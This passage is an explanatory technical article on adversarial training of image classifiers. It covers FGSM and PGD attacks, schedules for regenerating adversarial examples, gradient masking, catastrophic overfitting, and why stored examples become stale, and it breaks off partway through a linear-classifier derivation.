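# Why stored adversarial examples go stale during adversarial training, and how often to regenerate them

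## Adversarial training and when its examples are generated

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Many models, including image classifiers, give wrong answers when someone changes an input too slightly for a person to notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) built such inputs for every network they studied and called them adversarial examples. In adversarial training, the developer generates these examples and trains the model on them with their correct labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the method as one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient. It also says the method takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to keep generating examples throughout training.

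Generating adversarial examples takes a lot of compute, so a developer has to decide how often to do it. Each example exploits the weak points of one particular model, and training keeps changing the model. The developer can generate new examples against the current model at every training step, which takes the most compute. Or the developer can generate them once, or every so often, and reuse them, but the reused examples were made for an earlier version of the model.

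### The model, its loss and the limit on the attacker

An image classifier takes an image x, represented as a list of numbers, and returns a score for each possible label. The scores depend on the model's weights θ, which are often many millions of adjustable numbers. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on an image x whose correct label is y. It is near zero when the model is confident in the correct label, and it grows as the model's confidence shifts to other labels.

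Training lowers the loss through many small updates, also called training steps. In each one, the program draws a minibatch, a small group of images (128 is a common size), works out which way each weight should move to reduce the loss on that group, and moves each weight slightly that way. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and a run usually takes dozens of epochs. Most of the experiments here use one of two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes).

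The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image. Researchers limit its size to ε, because otherwise the attacker could replace the image with another. Usually, this means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, so each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. On MNIST it is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them even after changes this large.

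### Two attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The term ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, it gives how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function reduces each of these numbers to its sign, plus or minus one. Multiplying by ε then moves every pixel value the full permitted distance in the direction that raises the loss. The attack needs only one gradient, which backpropagation computes just as it computes gradients for the weights during training.

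Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of n inputs, to explain why such small changes do damage. If the weights have average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in its worst direction shifts the score by ε·m·n. Although ε is tiny, n is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and the shifts all add up. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. On GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time, an ε of 0.007 changed the model's classification of an example photograph. That ε is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record.

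For a truly linear classifier with two classes, FGSM gives the worst perturbation there is. For a network whose loss curves, the gradient at x can be a poor guide by the time the step has gone its full length. The remedy is to take many small steps and to recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the size of one step, and Π is projection, which moves any pixel value more than ε from its original value back to the limit. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used a version that starts from the clean image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point within the limit. For training on CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2 with ε at 8.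 Researchers write the number of steps after the name, so PGD-10 is a ten-step attack.

Both formulas contain θ. Whatever either attack produces, it produces against the weights the model had at that moment.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put the aim of adversarial training into one expression:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ within ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

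The inner maximisation is the search, for one image and fixed weights, for the permitted perturbation δ that raises the loss most. This is the same as attacking the model. The outer minimisation is the search for weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data, which is training. If the loss is small even at the worst δ, no permitted perturbation can fool the model.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that adversarial training approximates the worst-case risk and that the quality of the result depends on the strength of the attack. FGSM tries to find the maximum in one step, while PGD takes several. How close PGD comes has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and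 found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it cannot rule out an isolated, worse perturbation that gradients never lead to.

The maximum is inside the minimisation, so the objective uses the worst δ for the current θ. Every update changes θ, so strictly speaking, each one requires a new search for δ.

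### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack has altered them within ε. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has 93.6% clean accuracy but only 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images.

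A robust accuracy figure is meaningful only if the tester attacked the finished model itself. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model with 87.3% clean accuracy on images made with the same seven-step attack against three different targets. The model classified 50.0% of the images correctly when the attack targeted the model itself, 64.2% when it targeted an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it targeted a copy trained only on clean data. Tested only on the last set, the model would have seemed almost immune. Examples left over from an earlier stage of training can overstate robustness in the same way, because they were also made by attacking different weights.

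The attack also has to be strong. An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack missed a perturbation that works, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the worst perturbation. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published models. All but two had lower robust accuracy than their creators had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points.

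### Four schedules

After choosing an attack, a developer must also decide when to run it. In the pseudocode below, attack(θ, D) runs FGSM or PGD with weights θ on every image in D and returns the altered images with their correct labels, and update(θ, B) takes one training step on minibatch B. The pseudocode omits the clean images that developers often mix into the minibatches.

The simplest schedule is to generate once, before training:

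```
S ← attack(θ_old, training set)    # θ_old: a model trained earlier
for each epoch:
    for each minibatch B of S:
        θ ← update(θ, B)
```

The attack uses a model's weights to generate examples. A randomly initialised network has learned nothing yet, so the examples come from a model that is already trained.

Periodic generation repeats the attack on the whole training set every k epochs, where k is the refresh interval:

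```
for epoch e = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    if e is a multiple of k:
        S ← attack(θ, training set)
    for each minibatch B of S:
        θ ← update(θ, B)
```

A pool spreads the work out. The program keeps a store of examples and continually replaces part of it, as Szegedy and colleagues did in their first experiments:

```
S ← attack(θ, training set)
for each training step:
    R ← a few images chosen at random
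    replace the entries for R in S with attack(θ, R)
    B ← a random minibatch from S
    θ ← update(θ, B)
```

Generation at every training step stores nothing:

```
for each epoch:
    for each minibatch B of the training set:
        B′ ← attack(θ, B)
        θ ← update(θ, B′)
```

In this last loop, the attack always targets the weights that the next update will change. Kurakin and colleagues' algorithm, for example, generates its examples from the "current state of the network". This is still standard practice according to Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), who write in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that the usual PGD training perturbs every image at every update.

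Some methods that store perturbations still count as every-step generation, because they use the old perturbation only as the starting point for a new attack on the current model (a warm start). In the other three schedules, the model trains on old examples without updating them.

### Why anyone would store examples

The reason to store adversarial examples is to save computing time, and it is a strong one. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) timed ordinary adversarial training, which generates new examples at every step, on a single graphics card. They measured the time spent on the attack separately from the rest.

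| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, total | Of which the attack | Attack's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 39.7 seconds | 3,933 seconds | 3,723 seconds | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55 minutes | 2,027 minutes | 1,813 minutes | 89% |

The CIFAR-10 run, with a ten-step attack on a large network, took nearly 34 hours, while ordinary training took less than one. The attack's extra passes through the network explain part of this gap. A forward pass turns images into scores, and a backward pass turns the loss into gradients. Ordinary training needs one of each per minibatch. *SORA* (2026) counts eleven of each for PGD-10: ten for the attack and one for the update. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary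 step. Either multiple would turn 55 minutes into only eight to ten hours, not 34. The adversarial run also spent 214 minutes on work unrelated to the attack, compared with 55 minutes in ordinary training.

Generating adversarial examples still takes up much of the training time in newer work. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs under uniform conditions, which took 6,954 seconds with PGD and 1,996 seconds with FGSM. For object detectors, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes 85% to 99% of the time per batch to generating the perturbation.

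Shortening the attack reduces training time. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Zheng and colleagues, each extra attack step added about 177 minutes, so going from ten steps to one cut the total from 2,027 minutes to 435. It also cut robust accuracy, measured with a 20-step attack, from 47.07% to 22.3%. Attacking fewer images also saves time, and Asante and colleagues report robust accuracy as good or better when they perturb only 20 to 30% of each minibatch.

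Storing examples looks attractive compared with these alternatives because it keeps the attack at full strength and still covers every image. Running their ten-step attack only every fifth epoch would have saved Zheng and colleagues about 1,450 of the 2,027 minutes. However, the stored examples become outdated as the model continues to train.

### How old a stored example gets

The natural unit for a stored example's age is the update, so its age is the number of times the weights have changed between its generation and its use. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which makes 391 updates per epoch with minibatches of 128, the last on a smaller batch. If the examples are regenerated every k = 5 epochs, there are 5 × 391 = 1,955 updates between regenerations. The age then ranges from 0 for the first minibatch after a refresh to 1,954 updates for the last, with an average of 977.

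Even with k = 1, examples are 390 updates old by the end of each epoch. If a developer generates examples once and then trains for 100 epochs, the examples are 39,099 updates old by the end. That count doesn't include the difference between the new model and the old one used to generate the examples.

A pool has no fixed maximum age for its examples. Suppose it holds one example per image and the developer uses the same attack effort as with k = 5, enough to replace about 26 examples per training step. If the program picks those 26 at random, some entries stay in the pool for a very long time. Once the pool has settled, the average age is about 1,900 updates, roughly double the average under periodic generation, and more than a third of the entries are older than any example would be with k = 5. Replacing the oldest entries first eliminates these very old examples and brings the average back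 to about 977.

These ages are measured in updates, which differ in size. When Zheng and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with their own faster method, they lowered the learning rate (the factor that scales each change to the weights) from 0.1 to 0.001. Early in such a run, two thousand updates can make the model very different from the one the attack used, but late in the run they may barely change it.

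## What the early papers did and why their models stayed vulnerable

Nearly all the papers that established adversarial training between 2014 and 2017 used fresh examples, made against the model's current weights. The finished models were still easy to fool, and the age of the examples cannot explain that. For most of them, the better explanation is that the attack took a single gradient step, and the model could learn to defeat it without becoming robust.

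### When each paper generated its examples

Szegedy and colleagues, who wrote the first of the early papers, were the only ones to store adversarial examples. They kept a pool of them and mixed these with the original training images. A pool suited their attack because it needed a slow numerical optimisation for every image, which searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the network choose a particular wrong label.

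Szegedy and colleagues perturbed the images and also the outputs that each layer of the network passes to the next. They kept a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer and used each pool to train the layers above. They saw improvements only when they did this, and the examples for the higher layers seemed to help most.

A small network trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of clean MNIST test images. A network of the same size misclassified 1.6% of them with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout (switching off random units during training). Szegedy and colleagues did not report attacking the retrained network, so we can't tell from their experiment whether training on a pool makes a model robust.

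A year later, FGSM made the store unnecessary. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the attack into the training loss itself:

L̃(θ, x, y) = α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y)

The first term is the loss on the clean image and the second is the loss on its FGSM example. They set α to 0.5, so the two counted equally. The attack uses the same θ as the loss, so the program has to make a new example every time it computes the loss, which is at every training step. They wrote that they "continually update our supply of adversarial examples".

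Even this schedule has a small flaw, because each weight update ignores how the attack will respond to it. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so its derivative gives no information about how the perturbation would change, and the update treats the perturbation as fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues tried smoother attacks that let the update account for the response, but these improved clean accuracy much less.

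Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, stated the aim as a min-max problem two years before Mądry and colleagues did. Their algorithm uses the current network to compute a perturbation for each image in the batch, then trains only on the perturbed images.

Kurakin and colleagues used the method to train Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. In each minibatch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions made from the current weights. They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε. They trained on only clean images for the first 10,000 of roughly 150,000 updates, mainly so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained model.

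Neither Goodfellow and colleagues' method nor Kurakin and colleagues' stores adversarial examples or has a refresh interval, so it is wrong to credit either group with periodic generation. Kurakin and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, describe the 2014 method as "continually generating new adversarial examples at every step of training".

Loose descriptions of adversarial training may have added to the confusion. For example, *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) describes "standard adversarial training" as making adversarial examples, adding them to the training data and retraining. The retrained model resisted about 90% of the examples it had been trained on, but new ones that fooled it were easy to make, and the paper concludes that adversarial training is a "never-ending defense". That conclusion is fair when the examples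 are generated only once, but it does not apply to a method that makes new ones at every training step.

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) shows how training fails when the adversarial examples really are old. It compares two ways of training a logistic regression, a linear model. One used clean data plus ten PGD copies made against a frozen, ordinarily trained model. The other made its PGD examples during training. Both finished models were then attacked anew and scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class.

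| ε at test | Fixed examples | Examples made during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 69.6% | 74.0% |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 73.3% |
| 0.2 | 40.4% | 72.5% |

A linear model has no curvature that could make a gradient attack less effective, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain this gap. The figures for fixed examples are averages with no measure of spread, but a 32-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

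### What fresh one-step examples achieved

Goodfellow and colleagues were mostly interested in clean accuracy, which adversarial training improved. Error on clean MNIST images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and then to an average of 0.782% over five runs with a larger network. The larger network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 after ordinary training, but only 17.9% after adversarial training. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples.

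In that experiment, the adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for the original, undefended network, but only 17.9% of those made for itself. Examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also fools another. But this result is odd because an attack aimed at the model itself should do more damage. The difference is under two percentage points, but later papers found much larger ones.

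Huang and colleagues saw the more usual pattern. After adversarial training, their two-layer MNIST network correctly classified 97.4% of a fixed set of adversarial examples made for an ordinary network, but only 86.7% of those the same kind of attack made for the trained network. All their attacks relied on a single linear approximation of the network, so neither figure measures its accuracy against an attack with many steps.

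Kurakin and colleagues did run that test. For training they used a variant of FGSM that avoids the correct label. It finds the label that the model considers least likely, y_LL, and takes one step towards it:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_LL))

They tested the finished model with this one-step attack, an iterative version of it that takes up to 20 small steps, and an iterative version of ordinary FGSM. The table gives accuracy on the perturbed ImageNet images. Both models scored between 77% and 79% on clean images.

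| Test attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely label | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely label | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely label | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely label | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
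| Iterative FGSM | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The adversarially trained model was almost as accurate on one-step examples as on clean images. Its accuracy against one iterative attack at ε = 16 was only 1.5%, barely above the ordinary model's 0.7%, and against another, iterative FGSM, it did slightly worse than the ordinary model at every ε. Although the model had trained on fresh examples throughout, it had learned to resist only the one-step method used to make them.

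Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples. This took a lot of computation, gave no robustness, and significantly reduced accuracy on clean examples. They suspected that a much larger model might be necessary.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues had chosen the least likely label because ordinary FGSM made images easier to classify for a model trained on it. That model classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of the FGSM examples.

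They called this label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label in one simple, predictable step, so the perturbation can contain a recognisable pattern that depends on that label. A model that sees millions of such perturbations can learn to infer the label from the pattern. They counted a label as leaked if the model correctly classified an adversarial example made using the correct label but misclassified the corresponding example made without it.

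The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. Kurakin and colleagues also found leaking when they re-examined the MNIST classifier from 2014, but for at most 79 of 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

Label leaking makes accuracy against the training attack a poor guide to robustness, but it does not explain the 1.5%. That model was trained on least-likely-label examples, which do not leak the true label, and the iterative attack still defeated it.

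### How a model can weaken the attack it trains on

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gave a better explanation. One-step training replaces the worst perturbation in the min-max objective with the one that the one-step attack finds. A model can make the resulting loss small in two ways.

It can become robust, so that no permitted perturbation raises the loss much. Or it can become a model on which the attack works badly:

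L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over δ within ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here the loss at the FGSM example is far below the loss at the worst perturbation. The training loss is low, but the weak spots remain. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. It can occur because the weights θ determine both how the model scores an example and the gradient that the attack follows. An update that makes the gradient misleading lowers the training loss just as well as an update that removes a weak spot.

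The result is a form of gradient masking, in which a model still has weak spots but its gradient no longer points to them. Here the loss curves so sharply near the clean image that the gradient at that image is a poor guide for a full-length step.

Tramèr and colleagues checked this on the Inception v3 model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained, using a strong iterative attack to approximate the maximum of the loss. On average, the one-step attack reached about 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, also fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient was larger than in the ordinary model, so the loss near the image was steep, but in a direction that did not lead to the high loss the iterative attack found.

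This contradicted Kurakin and colleagues, who had reasoned that a model that resists one-step attacks would be fairly safe from an attacker who cannot see its weights. Such an attacker depends on transfer, and they had found that iterative examples transfer poorly. At ε = 16, 56% of successful FGSM examples carried over from one ordinary Inception v3 to another, but only 13% of those from the iterative least-likely-label attack did.

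Tramèr and colleagues, however, found that a one-step attack worked better without access to the model. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of fresh one-step examples made for it, and 36.3% of one-step examples made for Inception v4, a different and undefended network. The odd MNIST result from 2014 showed the same pattern, but the gap here is almost ten percentage points.

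The examples made for the adversarially trained model were also weaker against other models. On Inception v4, one-step examples made from an ordinary Inception v3 caused 39.2% errors, and those made from the adversarially trained version caused 31.1%. If the trained model had only learned to resist strong examples, the ones made from it should have stayed strong against Inception v4, which wasn't trained on adversarial examples. They didn't, so the attack itself was producing weaker examples.

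Tramèr and colleagues then found a way around the masking that still needed only one gradient. They moved every pixel value up or down at random by half of ε, then computed the gradient and took the remaining half-step. This raised the adversarially trained model's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps from the clean image produced an error rate of only 58.3%, because the gradient there was so misleading that a random first step worked better.

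A fresh example can thus be weaker than one made for another model. Training examples that barely raise the loss are not necessarily stale, because the model may have learned to resist the attack that produced them.

### Examples from fixed models, used on purpose

The degenerate minimum depends on the model's influence over its own training examples. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that influence with Ensemble Adversarial Training. For each batch, the method randomly picks either the current model or one of a few previously trained models with fixed weights. It generates one-step examples against the chosen model, then trains the current model on them together with clean images.

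This method deliberately uses adversarial examples that don't change as the model trains. A developer can compute the fixed models' gradients once for the whole training set and store them, although Tramèr and colleagues did not do this in their ImageNet runs. With two fixed models, only about a third of the adversarial batches need a new attack on the current weights.

The purpose was to resist black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the model's weights (unlike in a white-box attack). Tramèr and colleagues used five attacks to make examples on three other models not used in training, and on the three combined, and recorded the worst result. The table shows error rates, so lower is better.

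| Model and training | Clean | One-step, white-box | Worst black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
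| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Black-box errors fell by about seven points for both networks. The Inception ResNet v2 model came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition where entrants could not see the models they attacked. It correctly classified 95.3% of the attacked images, on a set the organisers had chosen to be easy.

Tramèr and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the gain. If a model resists the examples from the fixed models, its error on a future black-box attack has an upper bound, provided that the attack is not much stronger on average than those used in training. The bound covers only attacks similar to those from the fixed models.

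The method added little protection against white-box attackers. Under iterative attacks, and under the one-step attack with a random start, error rates were similar to those of the earlier adversarially trained model. Mądry and colleagues also objected that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks.

Adding a third fixed model cut the share of adversarial batches that targeted the current model from a third to a quarter. Black-box errors barely changed, but errors under the white-box one-step attack rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues attributed the rise to the smaller share of examples aimed at the current model. Part of it may also have come from reduced masking, which made the one-step attack stronger and therefore a more accurate test of the model's vulnerability. The attack reached 18% of the iterative attack's loss, compared with 13% with two fixed models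 and 7% after plain one-step training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, found that one-step training can reach the degenerate minimum very suddenly. In their CIFAR-10 runs with plain FGSM, the model first became reasonably robust. Then, within a couple of epochs, its accuracy under PGD dropped to zero, though it still resisted FGSM. They called this catastrophic overfitting.

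They also found that small changes to the attack could prevent it. All the runs below generated their examples at every training step, with ε at 8/255. The test was PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from the previous minibatch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% |
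| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues suggest that these models failed because the training perturbations lacked variety. Starting from the clean image, FGSM moves nearly every pixel value up or down by exactly ε, so the model can learn to resist only those extreme changes. A step of 16/255 from a random start has the same defect, because it is long enough to push every pixel value to the limit. When they attacked collapsed models with PGD, the successful perturbations did tend to lie between the extremes.

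The third row of the table shows a warm start that is crude because the old perturbation came from different images. It worked nearly as well as a random start, and seems to have helped simply because it wasn't zero.

The choice of random start also matters. Tramèr and colleagues had already tried training on their own randomised attack, on MNIST. Their model classified more than 90% of examples from that attack correctly, but only 18.0% under a 20-step PGD attack. Their random step moved every pixel value by the same amount, so the final perturbations still took only a few values. Wong and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds and got an average robust accuracy of 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Starting at a random point anywhere within the limit and taking a full-sized step gave 86.2%, with a standard deviation below one point.

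In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved the weights at short intervals to track the collapse. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next, and the fall took about 75 batches.

Over 100 batches around the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. Pan also measured the training loss along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. The model lost about three quarters of its robustness along that line, but the loss varied by no more than 7.5%, so almost nothing in the loss pushed the model back toward the robust weights.

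By the end, in Pan's account, the attack had no effect, and the program was in practice training on clean images even though it still computed a new attack for every batch.

The attack's direction began to drift 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. That is less than one epoch, so a check at the end of each epoch can come too late. A weak test can also mislead, since the collapsing model's measured robust accuracy rose to 86% under PGD with only three steps.

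Later work has made one-step training much more dependable. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, plain FGSM training reached 37.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and only because the protocol kept the best checkpoint from each run. The best one-step methods reached about 50%, compared with 50.5% for PGD training with averaged weights, and took well under half the time. Their results don't always carry over to harder datasets. NuAT, which penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images, scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, where PGD training with averaged weights scored 19.8%.

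Pan's own remedy is to test the model with PGD-10 after each epoch and to reset its weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped by more than eight points. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without this safeguard and none of four with it. Because only four runs used the safeguard, Pan calculates that the true collapse rate with it could be as high as 53%.

### The same schedule with a stronger attack

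Mądry and colleagues kept the schedule of the earlier papers but changed the attack to PGD, with a new random start each time an image appeared in training. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 45.8% under a 20-step attack, the strongest they tested. On MNIST, where they trained with 40 steps, robust accuracy was 89.3% under a 100-step attack with 20 restarts.

They also trained networks of the same design on FGSM examples. At the usual values of ε, these networks fitted the FGSM examples but did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. At smaller values of ε, the loss is often close to linear within the perturbation limit, so FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on.

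This comparison is better evidence about the attack than a comparison between papers, because the schedule and the network stayed the same. Wong and colleagues got similar results in their runs, with 0.00% for FGSM from the clean image and 50.69% for PGD-7. The work of Huang and colleagues also fits the pattern. In 2015 they already had the min-max objective and regenerated examples at every training step, but they approximated the inner maximisation with one attack step.

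The failed attempt by Kurakin and colleagues to train on iterative examples is harder to explain. Model size may be part of the reason, as they suspected. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained with PGD could end up giving every image the same label, and they used a network ten times wider than the standard one for their main CIFAR-10 result. Perturbation size may also matter. Wong and colleagues later trained ImageNet models with 43% robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 and 30% at 4/255, but Kurakin and colleagues had allowed perturbations of up to 16/255.

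The number of steps also doesn't fully determine how good a training attack is. The best one-step run by Wong and colleagues reached 46.06% robust accuracy, about the same as the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues, although on a different network and under a harder test. One gradient was enough when the random start kept the model from learning which perturbations the attack would produce. A good training attack keeps finding perturbations that raise the current model's loss until training ends, and both extra steps and a less predictable starting point help it do so.

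These results don't show how old an example can safely get. The early papers that tested robustness made new examples for the current model at every step, and the one that added examples from fixed models didn't try to keep those examples up to date.

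## Why a stored example stops being the worst case

A stored example contains the perturbation that raised the loss most for an earlier version of the model. Once the weights have changed, a different perturbation usually raises the loss more. The loss on the stored example then understates how vulnerable the model is, and training uses a gradient computed at the wrong point.

### The gradient of the worst-case loss

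Let φ(θ) be the robust loss on one image, which is the loss at the worst permitted perturbation:

φ(θ) = max over δ within ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

To lower φ by gradient descent, the program needs its gradient with respect to the weights. This looks hard to compute, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, makes it easy. The robust loss has the same gradient as the ordinary loss at the current worst perturbation:

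∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*(θ), y)

Here δ*(θ) is the worst perturbation for the weights θ, and the gradient on the right treats it as a constant. This works because δ*(θ) maximizes the loss. A small change in the weights may shift δ*(θ) slightly, but a slight shift near a maximum barely affects the loss. The program can therefore attack the model, hold the perturbation fixed and take an ordinary training step.

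The theorem justifies holding the perturbation fixed only for one small step. After the weights move from θ_old to θ, a stored perturbation gives the gradient ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*(θ_old), y). This is a correct gradient of the loss at the stored image, but generally not the gradient of φ.

Fresh examples don't fully meet the theorem's conditions either. The formula requires a single worst perturbation. If two perturbations tie for worst, a step that lowers the loss at one can raise it at the other, and this raises the robust loss, which is the higher of the two. Mądry and colleagues had stated that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the robust loss, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample.

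Cevher (2023) gives a simple example in the university lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. The maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ attains this maximum. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step against this gradient makes θ negative and raises |θ|. Cevher adds that this failure does not seem to matter in practice.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) also points out that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply, because the attack finds only an approximate maximum. According to the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, training works better the closer the attack comes to the true maximum. A stored example may start out as a good approximation, but it can get worse as the weights change.

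### A loss that is only a lower bound

The loss at a stored perturbation can never exceed the robust loss:

L(θ, x + δ_old, y) ≤ φ(θ)

The loss on a fresh PGD example also cannot exceed φ, because φ is the maximum over all permitted perturbations. But it is usually close to φ, because PGD has just searched for a high loss at the current weights. For a stored example, the gap can be any size.

Only a small φ guarantees that no permitted perturbation can fool the model, because the loss can be small at one perturbation and large at another. *From Approximation to Emergence* illustrates robust training as moving the decision boundary (where the model's answer changes) clear of the whole region around each image. A stored example is only one point in that region, so the boundary can move past it and still cut through the rest of the region.

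In the min-max objective, as the tutorial chapter explains, the attacker moves second and can tailor the attack to the finished weights. Storing examples also reverses this order, so the model adapts to attacks that are already fixed. This amounts to ordinary training on a slightly altered dataset, and a large enough network can drive its loss on that dataset to nearly zero without becoming robust.

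At that stage the stored examples also stop providing a useful gradient. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the attacker maximises max(x′, 0)² over x′ between −1 and 1. The maximum is at x′ = 1, and the function is flat below zero. If the program uses a point in the flat region, the gradient for the weights is zero and training cannot proceed, although the robust loss is still high.

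### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, we can calculate exactly how much a stored perturbation has weakened. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score be w·x + b. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right. The worst perturbation, −εy·sign(w), moves each input value by ε in the direction that lowers the margin. The total reduction is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

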